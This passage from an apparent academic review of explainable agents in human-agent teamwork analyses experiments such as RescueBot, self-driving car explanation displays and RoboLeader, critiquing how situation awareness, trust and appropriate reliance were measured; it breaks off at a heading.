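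| Why will it save all children first? | 2021 | Why | To have heard or inferred the norm behind the goal |

Half of the 2021 samples are "why" questions, but none of the 2022 questions are. Causal knowledge can help with a "what" question, since a person who knows the robot's rule can work out its next move, but it is unnecessary if the robot has announced the move.

A test consisting only of "what" questions can't show that explanation adds causal knowledge. Suppose Anna and Bram both hear a robot report where it is going and whom it has found, and both remember everything. Bram also learns from the robot's reasons how these facts are connected. Both listeners will get the same score on questions about the facts, so the test won't measure Bram's knowledge of the connections. If the reasons also gave Bram an extra fact and the test included a question about it, he would score higher even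 if he had ignored the word "because".

Extra facts of this kind probably affected the scores in the 2022 experiment. The version of RescueBot that only disclosed its actions said it was moving to an area. The explaining version added that it was going there to pick up a particular victim, which also tells a partner what it will do next. In the task where human and robot depended on each other most, the explaining version said it was forbidden to carry critically injured adults and could not tell injured babies apart. Two of the eight questions in that task asked which victims it couldn't carry or identify. Partners of the versions that gave no reasons had to infer the answers from the robot's requests for help. Knowing these limits is useful in a rescue, but a higher score on such questions may only mean people remembered an extra fact.

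### Predicting the next action

Prediction can reveal causal knowledge if the experimenter picks cases where the possible rules lead to different actions. Most of what Verhagen's cautious agent does in the simulation fits both a rule about heat and a rule about the last 50 minutes. A participant who believed either rule could therefore get full marks on a test that used only typical cases.

If the victim is far from the fire, the agent would keep the decision in a cool building with 40 minutes left, and a participant who believes in the time rule would predict this wrongly. With 20 minutes left in a cool building, the agent would hand the decision over, which a participant who believes in the heat rule would not expect. The building in the simulation is always hot at 40 minutes, so nobody could observe the first case. An experimenter would have to describe it and ask what the agent would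 do.

Paleja and colleagues used questions of both kinds. Their 48 participants watched recordings of a person and a robot building a house in the video game Minecraft. The robot fetched materials and made some of the parts. Each participant watched about ten minutes of play under each of three conditions. In one, they received no information about how the robot made decisions. In another, a short phrase such as "Chop Birch Wood" showed what it had decided. In the third, they saw a small decision tree with the conditions that led to each action. The phrase is what the 2021 framework calls disclosure, while the tree is close to a causal explanation. The recording stopped every two minutes for nine questions, three for each level of situation awareness.

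Scores on perception questions, such as what the robot was doing or how much wood was in the chest, did not differ significantly across the three conditions. People could see both players' screens, so they needed no help with these. If Paleja and colleagues had asked only these questions, they would have found no benefit from the tree. On comprehension questions, people did better with the phrase than with no information, and better still with the tree. On projection questions, only the tree did significantly better than no information.

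The answers to the comprehension questions don't show that the phrase taught people why the robot acted. Some questions were about whether the robot could chop birch wood under its current strategy, and a person who had just read "Chop Birch Wood" could say yes. Others were about whether the robot took account of things such as what the human was doing. These come closer to testing causal knowledge, but a person can know that something affects the robot's actions without knowing how.

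The projection questions were harder. One asked what the human should do to get the robot to chop wood when the chest already held ten pieces. Another asked which conditions had to hold before it would mine cobblestone. In Pearl's terms, these are questions about intervention. The tree had only four endings, so people may have remembered a branch, but the branch stated how the action depended on the conditions. The set also included a plain question about the robot's next action, and the published results combine all the projection questions, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from knowing the conditions.

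### Asking what it would do if things were different

Self-driving cars provide a more realistic test. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that displays the situations a car's planning software has recognised, such as "Close to another vehicle". On a private track, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pickup zone. The safety driver assumed the zone was the cause, but the display indicated that it was the parked cars nearby. When the driver moved away from them and switched self-driving back on, the car set off.

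At another spot, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone while the display showed a stopped vehicle ahead that did not exist. The team removed the cone, and the car stopped in the same place again. In both cases, the driver's first idea about the cause implied a prediction that the team could test by changing one thing. Few experiments on understanding allow such a direct check on the answer.

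Kenny and colleagues then showed recordings of the track events to nine drivers and engineers from the self-driving company Motional and 30 members of the public. Participants chose between two possible reasons for what the car had done and predicted what it would do in a changed situation. They watched again with the display visible and answered the same questions. Beliefs about the reason improved for eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 others. In both groups, people whose beliefs improved also tended to improve in their predictions, which is some evidence that a prediction test can stand in for a "why" question. However, "improved" included becoming more confident in an answer that was already right, and no comparison group watched the recordings twice without the display.

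A larger study used SAGAT with recordings from public roads in Las Vegas. Of the 99 people whose answers counted, 51 saw which situations the car had recognised and 48 saw its speed and steering. After each clip, everyone answered six two-option questions: four about perception, one about why the car was acting as it was, and one about what it would do if something changed. The table gives the first group's advantage in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*).

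| Type of question | Surprising events | Ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: what are the car's inputs? | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| Comprehension: why is it doing that? | 1.00 | −0.51 |
| Projection: what would it do if …? | 0.61 | −0.14 |

All three differences for surprising events were significant. The advantage was largest for perception, perhaps because the display nearly gave the answers, and smallest for the "what if" question, which required people to apply what they had seen to a new case. Kenny and colleagues conclude that the explanations did no significant harm in ordinary driving. This holds after their adjustment for multiple comparisons, but in groups of this size a difference of −0.51 would have been significant without it. People may have looked for a special reason when the car was driving normally.

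The study also shows how hard it can be to decide which answers are correct. Experimenters can usually check answers about what an agent did against a recording, but to mark a "why" answer they must know the agent's real reason. For safety, a human was driving in the Las Vegas clips while the software ran in the background. The researchers picked surprising moments when the human's driving resembled what the software had done on the track. The "correct" reason was therefore one that would have applied to the software, not the cause of the movement participants saw.

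### Feeling that one understands

People can be sincerely wrong about how much they understand. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. After writing out step by step how a device worked, people rated their understanding lower. The effect was much weaker for facts such as the names of capital cities, for procedures such as baking biscuits and for the plots of films.

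People were therefore worst at judging their knowledge of how things work, which is the knowledge that makes an agent understandable in the 2021 framework. Rozenblit and Keil suggest this is partly because people can see many of a device's parts and mistake this for knowing how the parts interact. A robot that reports its every move might likewise lead its partner to overestimate how well they know how it works. If so, questionnaires will be least reliable for the kind of knowledge that explanations are supposed to add.

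Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion among users of AI explanations in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021). They studied 40 people without technical training in supervised sessions and 107 online workers. Participants saw how much each feature had contributed to individual predictions and tried to work out from this how the model behaved in general. They felt they understood the model less well once the researchers examined their understanding. The model made predictions and was not an agent pursuing goals, but a firefighter who hears one reason at a time has to generalise in much the same way.

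Felt and tested understanding also differed in the 2022 experiment. Compared with a silent robot, disclosure without reasons clearly raised people's ratings of their own understanding, but it hardly changed their SAGAT scores in the more interdependent task (59% against 56%). This is weaker evidence of an illusion of understanding than it looks, because people filled in the questionnaire only once, after both tasks, and disclosure did raise their scores in the other task. The two measures also cover different things, since a person may know how a robot works but forget which rooms it has searched.

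The published questionnaire analysis also appears to contain an error. Its average ranks imply 144 scores, but only 72 people took part and each answered once, so the analysis seems to count everyone twice. Double counting makes the result look more certain than it is, but the difference between the disclosing and silent robots is so large that it would probably still be significant if each person were counted once.

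To find people who wrongly believe they understand, an experimenter needs both their answers and their confidence in them. Kenny and colleagues combined the two by treating confidence in a wrong answer as a negative number. A driver who was wrongly sure that the cone had stopped the car would score lower than one who only suspected it. Both would be wrong on an ordinary test, and the confident driver would score higher on a questionnaire.

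## What happened when people worked with agents that stay silent, disclose or explain?

The 2022 experiment with RescueBot came close to the test that the 2021 framework proposed. Verhagen and colleagues asked 72 people, mostly aged 25 to 34, to rescue victims together with a simulated robot, and varied how much the robot told them. Compared with silence, disclosure and explanation both led to clearly higher trust and a stronger feeling of understanding the robot. Explanation did not score significantly higher than disclosure on any measure.

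### Four versions of one robot

The team worked in a two-dimensional grid with nine areas. Eight injured victims lay among 20 healthy ones, and the team had ten minutes to bring the injured ones to a drop zone in a set order. Each participant did this twice during an online meeting, once with low interdependence and once with high. In the low-interdependence task, the human and robot had separate drop zones and four victims each, so they could largely ignore each other. In the high-interdependence task, they shared one drop zone and one list of eight victims. RescueBot also needed help with critically injured adults, whom it couldn't carry, and with injured babies, whom it couldn't tell apart.

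Each participant worked with one of four versions of the robot, with 18 people per version. The silent version sent messages only to ask for help. The disclosing version also reported its actions, findings and suggestions, and the explaining version added reasons to these reports. The adaptive version gave most reasons once and then left them out. When less than five minutes remained, it also stopped reporting that it was searching an area or carrying a victim. All four versions searched areas and carried victims in the same way.

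The table shows some of the messages, slightly shortened.

| The disclosing robot reports | The explaining robot adds |
|---|---|
| Moving to this area | to pick up this victim |
| Moving to this area | to search for this victim, and because it is the closest unsearched area |
| Found this victim here | because you told me the victim was here |
| Waiting for you at the drop zone | because the previous victim should be collected first |
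| I suggest you pick up this victim | because the area is far away and you can move faster |
| Taking this victim to the drop zone | because the victim should be delivered there for treatment |

Some of these reasons are much more useful than others. A partner who learns why the robot is waiting knows that the next victim is holding up the whole team, but the reason for taking a victim to the drop zone gives people almost no new information, since that was the point of the game. The experiment tested a mixture of helpful and obvious explanations, so its results may understate how much well-chosen explanations can help.

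### What differed and what did not

The next table gives the main results. It shows trust, reliance, perceived understanding and team performance as average ranks among all the scores, because the scores were unevenly distributed. A higher rank means a higher score, and the maximum is 144. Situation awareness is the percentage of correct answers when the experimenter paused the task, and workload is a self-rating from 0 to 100. The figures for workload and team performance are averages across the two tasks.

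| Measure | Silent | Disclosing | Explaining | Adaptive | Significant differences between versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (rank) | 33 | 85 | 84 | 88 | All three others above silent |
| Perceived understanding (rank) | 33 | 74 | 94 | 90 | All three others above silent |
| Reliance (rank) | 56 | 70 | 78 | 86 | Explaining and adaptive above silent; adaptive above disclosing |
| Situation awareness, low interdependence | 18.1% | 42.4% | 47.1% | 44.1% | All three others above silent |
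| Situation awareness, high interdependence | 56.3% | 59.1% | 70.9% | 68.9% | Explaining above silent |
| Workload | 42.0 | 36.9 | 33.7 | 35.3 | None |
| Team performance (rank) | 55 | 78 | 82 | 75 | None |

The three communicating robots received almost identical trust scores, so giving reasons seems to have added little to trust once people knew what the robot was doing. Perceived understanding was higher with the explaining robot than with the disclosing one, but the difference was not significant, even in an analysis that seems to have counted each participant twice.

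Longer messages did not measurably increase workload. People who worked with the explaining robot reported the lowest average workload, although the differences between versions could be due to chance. Participants read short texts in a game and replied by pressing buttons, so the result is weak evidence about the workload of a firefighter listening to a radio in a noisy building.

Interdependence had larger effects than the robot's communication style on several measures. When people depended more on the robot, they trusted it less, reported a higher workload (39.4 versus 34.5) and performed worse as a team. Trust in the silent robot, however, hardly changed, perhaps because it was already low. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the other versions less because the extra dependence came from the robot's limitations, or because people judge a partner more critically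 when they need it.

### Why people left more victims to the robot

The experiment measured reliance by counting the victims whom the participant found first and RescueBot then rescued. People relied more on the adaptive robot than on the disclosing one, although both made the same reports and the adaptive robot gave most of its reasons only once. The difference seems to support giving reasons, but it is unclear why giving most of them only once would be enough.

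The answer is probably in the first message in the table of examples. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that people were more willing to leave a victim to the robot when they heard that it was going to fetch that victim. The adaptive robot always included this information, but the disclosing robot never did. "I am going to the kitchen to fetch the boy" states a plan, which a robot could disclose without giving a reason. The higher reliance may therefore come from a useful fact that the disclosing robot happened to leave out.

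Consistent with this account, when the task became more interdependent, people working with the silent and disclosing robots carried out a significantly larger share of the rescues themselves, but those working with the explaining and adaptive robots did not. Verhagen and colleagues speculate that explanations help partners divide the work, which is easier if each knows whom the other is fetching.

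The differences in reliance are also fairly fragile. The paper mentions no correction for comparing all six possible pairs of robots, and a standard correction would leave only the difference between the adaptive and silent robots significant.

Reliance was much lower in the more interdependent task, and Verhagen and colleagues suggest that lower trust may have caused this. The rules of the two tasks are a simpler explanation. In the low-interdependence task, half the victims belonged to the robot from the start, so people who found those victims would normally leave them to the robot. In the more interdependent task, the robot couldn't carry critically injured adults. People could have trusted the robot equally in both tasks and still left fewer victims to it in the more interdependent one.

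### How much better informed were people?

In the low-interdependence task, partners of the silent robot answered 18% of the questions correctly, about what they would have got by guessing. They had no need to watch the robot and heard nothing from it. In the other task, they scored 56%. Verhagen and colleagues think people pay more attention to a robot when they need it, and the silent robot's requests for help also gave its partners some information. But the questions differed between the tasks, so the size of the increase is hard to interpret.

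In the more interdependent task, only the explaining robot did significantly better than the silent one, but this doesn't establish that explaining works better than disclosing. The explaining robot's partners scored 11.8 percentage points higher than the disclosing robot's, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It would have been significant had it been the only planned comparison. Judging by the published averages and spreads, the true difference could plausibly be from about 2 to 22 points.

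Even if the 12-point difference is real, it might not come from causal knowledge. The explaining robot's reasons contained the answers to two of the eight questions in this task. If its partners answered one more of those two correctly than the disclosing robot's partners did, that would account for the whole gap, because each question is worth 12.5 points. The published results combine all eight questions, so we can't tell whether this happened.

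The groups were also small. With 18 people per version, an experiment will probably detect a difference of about 14 points on this test but will often miss smaller ones. The lack of a significant difference between disclosing and explaining is therefore only weak evidence that they are equally good. Explaining shows no sign of an advantage on trust, where the average ranks differ by about one. The results for perceived understanding and awareness lean toward explaining but are inconclusive.

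RescueBot was slow but made no errors, such as mistaking a healthy victim for an injured one or giving a bad reason. The experiment could therefore show whether people relied on the robot more, but not whether explanations helped them notice when to rely on it less. A later experiment by the group, with 80 participants, included an agent that violated people's trust, but the experiment varied interdependence, not how much the agent explained.

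### What is left of the first two claims

The framework's first claim is that causal explanation gives people more knowledge than disclosure does. The 2022 results suggest this but do not confirm it. The experiment much more strongly supports a weaker claim, that people know more about a robot that communicates than about one that does not, at least when they could otherwise ignore the robot.

The second claim links this knowledge to better teamwork. Verhagen and colleagues looked for characteristics associated with high team performance, which they measured as the average of three percentages: time left, victims delivered and victims delivered in the right order. In the more interdependent task, each additional percentage point on the awareness test was associated with a 0.27-point increase in performance, compared with 0.10 in the other task. Lower workload and more messages from the human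 were also associated with better performance, but trust was not.

This gives the second claim some support, since knowledge of the robot mattered more when people needed it more. However, people who found the game easy may have had more time to watch the robot, in which case skill would explain both their knowledge and their performance. The effect is also modest. In the more interdependent task, the explaining robot's partners scored about 15 points higher on awareness than the silent robot's, which would correspond to about four points of performance. The test also contained no "why" questions, so it offers no evidence about the value of knowing why.

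### Adapting explanations to the person

The adaptive RescueBot adjusted its messages to the time and to what it had already explained, but it had no information about its partner's state. In *Personalized Agent Explanations for Human-Agent Teamwork* (2023), Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues tried to adapt explanations to the person. Sixty people had eight minutes to rescue victims in a similar simulated world, with added trees, stones and boulders blocking the way. They earned six points for each critically injured victim and three for each mildly injured one.

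Whenever the robot found a victim or an obstacle, it suggested what to do. It could also state how confident it was, which features of the situation had most influenced the suggestion, and what would have changed it. The researchers based the suggestions and explanations on the decisions of nine people who had considered the same dilemmas.

Four versions of the robot used different rules for deciding how much of this reasoning to provide:

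- One estimated the person's trust from how often they followed its suggestions, and explained more when trust fell.
- One compared the team's score with a predicted score, and explained more when the team fell behind.
- One estimated the person's workload, and explained more when workload fell.
- One varied the amount at random, as a baseline.

People trusted the robot that adapted to trust more than they trusted the baseline. They also trusted the one that adapted to workload more than the baseline (3.77 against 3.43 on a five-point scale), although it did not significantly reduce their workload. People were more satisfied with the explanations from the robot that adapted to performance (4.23 against 3.74 out of five), but they averaged 19.2 points with it and 25.0 with the baseline, a difference of about the points given for one critically injured victim.

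Verhagen and colleagues think the extra reading probably caused the lower scores. A team that fell behind received longer explanations, which took more time to read and could have put it further behind. The rule makes sense if people do badly because they need more reasons, but they may just be short of time. People may have liked these explanations because they were thorough. A designer who looked only at satisfaction would have chosen the robot with the worst results.

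The trust rule has a similar weakness. Someone who rejects a suggestion may distrust the robot, or may trust it in general but know better in this case. A robot that responds to every rejection with more arguments may talk people out of good decisions. The study did not test whether the added trust was deserved.

These findings are tentative because there were only 15 people per version and the researchers compared three robots with the baseline on several measures. If we correct for the three comparisons on each measure, only the difference in satisfaction remains significant. The baseline also gave explanations, in randomly varying amounts, so the study can help designers choose between rules for adapting explanations, but it does not show whether adapting them is better than always giving one short reason.

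### Explaining who should make a moral decision

In the 2025 experiment in Verhagen's thesis, agents had to explain why a decision should be theirs or a person's. Seventy-two people each supervised the two agents described earlier, one cautious and one more autonomous, in burning office buildings. Both agents hand a decision to the person when the decision's moral sensitivity score exceeds a threshold. The decisions included whether to put out a fire or evacuate victims first, and whether to send in firefighters. Participants could take a decision away from the agent or give one back to it.

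Each time, the agent displayed the situation, the options, the sensitivity score and who would decide. One group of participants saw only this information. A second group also saw a chart of how much each feature, such as the temperature, had raised or lowered the score. Instead of the chart, the third group saw a list of possible good and bad consequences of both options, which the researchers had written in advance.

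People who saw the consequences overruled the agents' choice of decision-maker significantly more often. Their mean rank for how often they let that choice stand was 59, compared with 78 for people who saw feature contributions and 80 for people who saw nothing extra. When they overruled an agent, they mostly took the decision themselves. With the more autonomous agent, they did this increasingly often as sensitivity rose above about 4.1, while the other two groups did not. This pattern comes from an exploratory analysis with as few as 12 decisions at some sensitivity levels.

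Verhagen also pooled all the decisions (roughly 1,900, judging by the published statistics) and found only a weak association between the kind of explanation and what people did (0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1). That analysis treats each person's decisions as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The ranking avoids this problem because it compares people. The three groups also did not differ significantly in how much they said they agreed with the agents, so the consequences changed what people did without changing their stated opinion.

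Interviews with 22 participants suggest a reason. Five people who had seen the consequences and four who had seen the feature contributions said they took over decisions because humans should be in control or responsible. Nobody without extra information gave this reason. One participant in that group said they judged each situation for themselves because they did not understand how the agent calculated sensitivity.

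The list of consequences was not an explanation of the agent under the 2021 framework, because the consequences played no part in the agent's choice of who would decide. The chart was much closer to a causal explanation because it showed what had produced the score. Yet only the list detectably changed how often people intervened. Knowing what could happen to the firefighters may be more useful to someone deciding whether to send them into a building than knowing why the agent handed over the decision.

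The experiment shows that people took more responsibility, but not that they used it well. Almost everyone rescued nearly all the victims, and the kind of explanation made no significant difference to the number rescued. Verhagen used survey participants' comfort with agents deciding to identify the range where Verhagen thought people should step in. Within that range, participants in the experiment took over only 27% of the decisions that the more autonomous agent had kept.

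The kind of explanation also had no significant effect on trust in the agents' competence or morality. This resembles the 2022 result, since all three groups already received a good deal of disclosure. But people had more moral trust in the cautious agent. Verhagen suggests that agents' behaviour contributes more to trust than their explanations.

### Missing a large difference

The cautious agent handed over 71% of the decisions and the more autonomous agent 19%, but only 53% of participants noticed a difference between them. Participants had worked with each agent for up to 15 minutes and had seen a reason or a score for every allocation. Explaining decisions one at a time therefore does not ensure that people see the overall pattern.

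Of the 38 people who noticed, 22 preferred the cautious agent and 11 the more autonomous one. Verhagen cites this to support the conclusion that people prefer more involvement. But those 22 are less than a third of all participants, so the stronger evidence is that people overruled the more autonomous agent more often.

The experiment also measured "meaningful human control", the idea that people should remain in control of an agent's behaviour and morally responsible for it. Verhagen combined five measures: how much control people felt they had, their awareness of the situation, their knowledge of the agent, how appropriately they intervened and how responsible they felt. The final score was the lowest of the five, on the principle that control is only as good as its weakest part. This score averaged about 51% with the cautious agent and 47% with the other. Knowledge of the agent was most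 often the lowest measure, in 39% of cases.

The kind of explanation did not significantly affect this score, but the score could easily miss an improvement. For example, it would not change if an explanation increased someone's sense of responsibility while their knowledge of the agent remained low. The knowledge test was also a poor way to detect what people had learned from the chart. On why an agent would keep a decision or hand it over, the correct answer was that the predicted sensitivity was below or above the threshold, and all three groups had seen the predicted sensitivity on the screen. No question covered how much a change in temperature or time would move the predicted sensitivity, which only the chart showed.

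### A trial with a real robot

The last experiment in the thesis used a physical robot, though a small one in a building made of moving boxes. Waste bins with sad faces represented victims, books represented obstacles, and the researchers blurred the robot's camera to imitate smoke. They compared steering the robot by joystick with TEAMS, a system that Verhagen's group developed after discussions with firefighters.

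With TEAMS, the operator marks doors, victims and obstacles on a map. The program uses 22 rules to score the places the robot could go next. For example, a place scores very high if it is close to both a door and a victim and the robot can get there quickly. The program proposes the three best places, the operator picks one, and the robot drives there by itself. To explain the proposals, the screen shows the scores on the map, and a chart compares the three best places with the three worst on the features used to score them. Operators can hide some of this information if they find it distracting.

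Four people tried both methods in person, facing away from the robot so that they had to use the screen. The medians were:

| | Joystick | TEAMS |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 3 | 0.5 |
| Rooms explored | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| Victims found | 75% | 33% |

TEAMS was gentler on the robot but found fewer than half as many victims in the same time. The participants still valued it because they found the joystick frustrating and liked having the robot propose destinations and avoid obstacles. Two of the four said they hardly used the chart that explained the proposals. One of them suggested setting the display options once, before the mission.

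Another 26 people watched recordings of the two methods and came to the opposite view. They thought TEAMS would involve more work (49.6 against 38.6 out of 100) and rated it less usable (47.0 against 64.6). They also expected its operator to have less situation awareness, and many described the joystick as easier. Their trust in the two robots did not differ significantly. Verhagen concludes that recordings are a poor substitute for working with a robot, since viewers don't experience how hard it is to steer. That is plausible, but the viewers were right that TEAMS was slow, and the video of it was two minutes longer than the other.

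A firefighting expert who watched the recordings agreed with the people who had used the robot. He thought the proposed destinations were better than steering by camera in smoke, and preferred that people identify victims and doors themselves. He also wanted the option of manual control, and warned against making the system too complicated.

The trial can't show whether the explanations helped, because TEAMS also differed from the joystick in driving itself and proposing destinations, and no one tested a version that made proposals without giving reasons. With four people, even the large differences in rooms and victims are only suggestive. The trial is more useful as a warning that operators may ignore an explanation that is always on the screen.

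### How much to tell, and when

Verhagen's thesis suggests that agents should explain when interdependence is high and only disclose when it is low. This makes sense, since a person who depends on a robot has more use for its reasons, but nobody has yet shown that the value of reasons themselves increases with interdependence. The suggestion rests on the finding that explanation beat silence under high interdependence while disclosure did not. The 2022 analysis found that the effect of communication style on awareness depended on the task, but much of this came from the silent robot, whose partners improved from 18% to 56%. The explaining robot's lead over the disclosing one grew from about 5 points to 12, and only the second task had questions about the limitations that the explaining robot mentioned.

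The case for not repeating reasons is stronger. The adaptive RescueBot gave most of its reasons only once, and its partners did not differ significantly from those of the explaining robot on any measure. In a ten-minute game, people can probably remember that the robot is forbidden to carry critically injured adults. On a mission lasting several hours, or after a change of crew, a robot might have to repeat this. It should also explain again if the reason changes, because a partner who hears only "moving to the kitchen" will assume the old reason still applies.

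The information in a message may matter more than whether it is phrased as an explanation. Telling a partner which victim the robot is about to fetch helps them avoid duplicating work, and telling a supervisor what could go wrong helps them decide whether to step in. Both messages concern what the person should do next, and neither has to reveal how the agent reached its decision. A robot with time for only one sentence might do best to state the fact that would change its partner's next action, and explain its reasoning when the partner asks or has time to listen.

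Timing is harder to automate. The 2021 framework recommended explaining when people have time to spare, but the robot that gave the longest explanations to teams that were falling behind followed a rule that ignored this. An agent that estimates its partner's workload could avoid the problem, but only if the estimate is right. TEAMS leaves the choice to the operator, who knows how busy they are but may not realise that they have misunderstood the robot. Verhagen proposes comparing the two approaches directly to find out which is better for understanding, workload, trust and performance.

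## Does knowing more about an agent lead people to trust and use it appropriately?

Knowing an agent's reasons sometimes helps people reject its bad advice. In other experiments, it made no difference or made people more willing to accept whatever the agent advised. RescueBot never made a mistake, but researchers have built errors into other agents to see whether people notice them. The people who trusted these agents most did not always use them best, so the results depend on how an experimenter defines success.

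### Counting good and bad reliance

Suppose a robot proposes a room to search 20 times during a training exercise, and the instructor knows that 15 of the proposals are right. A firefighter accepts 16 of them:

| | Firefighter accepts | Firefighter overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Robot is right (15 times) | 14 | 1 |
| Robot is wrong (5 times) | 2 | 3 |

She relied on the robot appropriately 17 times out of 20, or 85%, by accepting 14 right proposals and overriding three wrong ones. She also accepted two wrong proposals, which researchers call misuse, and rejected one right proposal, which they call disuse.

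Her reliance, meaning the share of proposals she accepted, was 80%. A colleague who accepted all five wrong proposals and only 11 of the right ones would also have a reliance of 80%, but he would have relied on the robot appropriately only 55% of the time. Someone who trusted the robot completely would accept all 20 proposals and be right 75% of the time. That person would have the highest trust and reliance of the three, but would do worse than the firefighter, who sometimes overrode the robot.

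The overall percentage can also mislead, because it depends on how often the agent is right. If the robot were right 19 times out of 20, a person who accepted everything would score 95% without noticing any errors. It is better to report how much of the right advice people accept and how much of the wrong advice they reject. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes well-calibrated trust in these terms. The firefighter accepted 93% of the right proposals and rejected 60% of the wrong ones.

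Some researchers combine the two rates in a measure called sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of right proposals that a person accepts, and F is the share of wrong proposals they accept. The function z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. For the firefighter, H is 0.93 and F is 0.40, so d′ = 1.50 − (−0.25) = 1.75. Someone who accepted 80% of the right proposals and 80% of the wrong ones would have a d′ of zero, because they could not tell right proposals from wrong ones.

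These measures count all errors equally, although sending a crew into a collapsing room is much worse than searching an empty one. They also don't show whether the robot changed the firefighter's decision. She may have accepted a correct proposal because she had already reached the same conclusion.

### Adding one kind of information at a time

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, asked people to direct a team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Its recommendation was wrong in three missions out of eight because of outside information, such as what the commander wanted.

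Each participant worked with three versions of the agent, which Mercado's group based on Chen's levels of transparency. The first gave only the plans. The second added reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and how much ground their sensors could cover. The third also included what the agent was unsure about, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. The table uses figures from Bhaskara's review. The last column combines the two rates, weighted for five right recommendations and three wrong ones.

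| What the agent provided | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Appropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

People who saw only the plans did little better than the 63% they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. Seeing reasons helped people both accept right advice and reject wrong advice, while statements of uncertainty helped almost only with rejecting wrong advice. Mercado and colleagues also found that trust rose, but decision time and workload did not.

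This experiment is the best case for telling people more, but its conditions were favourable. Bhaskara points out that the supporting information was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. People could therefore accept the agent's reasons and check only whether it had overlooked something. The experiment also can't show whether the statements of uncertainty would have worked without the reasons, because no version included those statements alone.

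Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) found in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* that giving people more information about an agent's reasoning could undo the benefit of giving them a simple reason. Sixty people each supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching for threats and answering questions from their commander. An agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, 12 of them right and six wrong. Icons on the map showed possible hazards on the current route, and the commander sent messages saying whether each hazard was real or had cleared.

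One group received only the suggestion to change route. Another also learned the reason, such as dense fog in the area. The last group learned the reason and how many hours ago the agent had received the report. Each group had 20 people.

| | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
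| Trust, on a scale from 12 to 84 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| Share of all suggestions accepted | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Appropriate reliance | 77% | 88% | 81% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

The last three rows are calculated from the first two and are approximate because they use group averages. People who received a simple reason accepted significantly fewer wrong suggestions than either of the other groups. Of the eight people who accepted all six wrong suggestions, six had received no reasons. The improvement in total correct decisions was smaller and not quite statistically significant.

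The group that used the agent best also trusted it least, but the difference in trust was significant only in comparison with the group that saw the age of the reports. A designer who chose a version by its scores on the trust questionnaire would have picked the one that showed the age of the reports, and operators would have accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as with the simple reason.

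Giving a simple reason probably helped because people could check it. If RoboLeader suggested avoiding fog and the commander had just reported that the fog had cleared, the suggestion was clearly out of date. Everyone could see the same clue in the map icon, but people with several other things to watch may have needed the reminder.

It is less obvious why the age of the report did harm, since an old report should make people more suspicious. Wright and colleagues think it created ambiguity. A four-hour-old report of fog might still be correct, and the message didn't indicate how much its age mattered. Mercado's statements of uncertainty were easier to use because they identified what information the agent lacked.

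Wright's group then ran a second experiment with 60 other people, in which the map also showed hazards on the alternative route. RoboLeader's reasons were longer and included how it had weighed each hazard. This time the reasons made no significant difference. People accepted an average of 1.00 wrong suggestions without reasons, 0.90 with reasons and 1.50 when they also saw the age of the reports.

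The better map seems to have had a larger effect than the reasons. When given no reasons, people accepted far fewer wrong suggestions than in the same condition of the first experiment (1.00 against 3.25). But they made only about 13 correct decisions out of 18, compared with about 14 before, so they must have rejected three or four right suggestions each, compared with about one in the first experiment. Knowing more about the roads made people more critical of the agent but no better at telling its right suggestions from its wrong ones.

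### Warnings before a car brakes

Drivers have much less time to consider an explanation than someone choosing a route. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, studied 64 students in a driving simulator. The car braked by itself when something such as debris or a pedestrian appeared in the road, and about a second beforehand a voice gave one of three warnings:

- "Car is braking."
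- "Obstacle ahead."
- "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead."

A fourth group heard no warning. Koo and colleagues called the first message "how" information and the second "why" information. Under the 2021 framework, both would count as disclosure, since the first reports an action and the second reports a perception. Only the combined message connects the action to the perception.

Drivers who heard only that the car was braking ran over the edge of the road an average of 2.81 times, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard about both the braking and the obstacle. Among drivers who were not told that the car was braking, hearing about the obstacle made no difference. The article's summary attributes better driving to "why" information, but this was true only when drivers were also told that the car was braking.

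Koo and colleagues suggest that the message "Car is braking" encouraged drivers to feel that the car was in charge. The drivers then steered less carefully, even though the car did not steer for them. This would be over-reliance, but the experiment did not measure reliance directly. The car braked only for real hazards, so drivers never had to decide whether to override it.

The result is also fragile. Koo's group examined six measures of driving, including collisions and missed stop signs, and found a difference only in road-edge excursions. That difference would fall just short of statistical significance after a standard correction for testing six measures.

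The drivers' opinions did not match their driving. They accepted the car more readily when they were told about the obstacle, whether or not they were also told about the braking. Koo and colleagues also report that the combined message made drivers more anxious, possibly because it gave them too much to take in. That finding is doubtful because the article states that higher scores mean better feelings, and on that scale the published scores show the opposite.

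### What the reviews found

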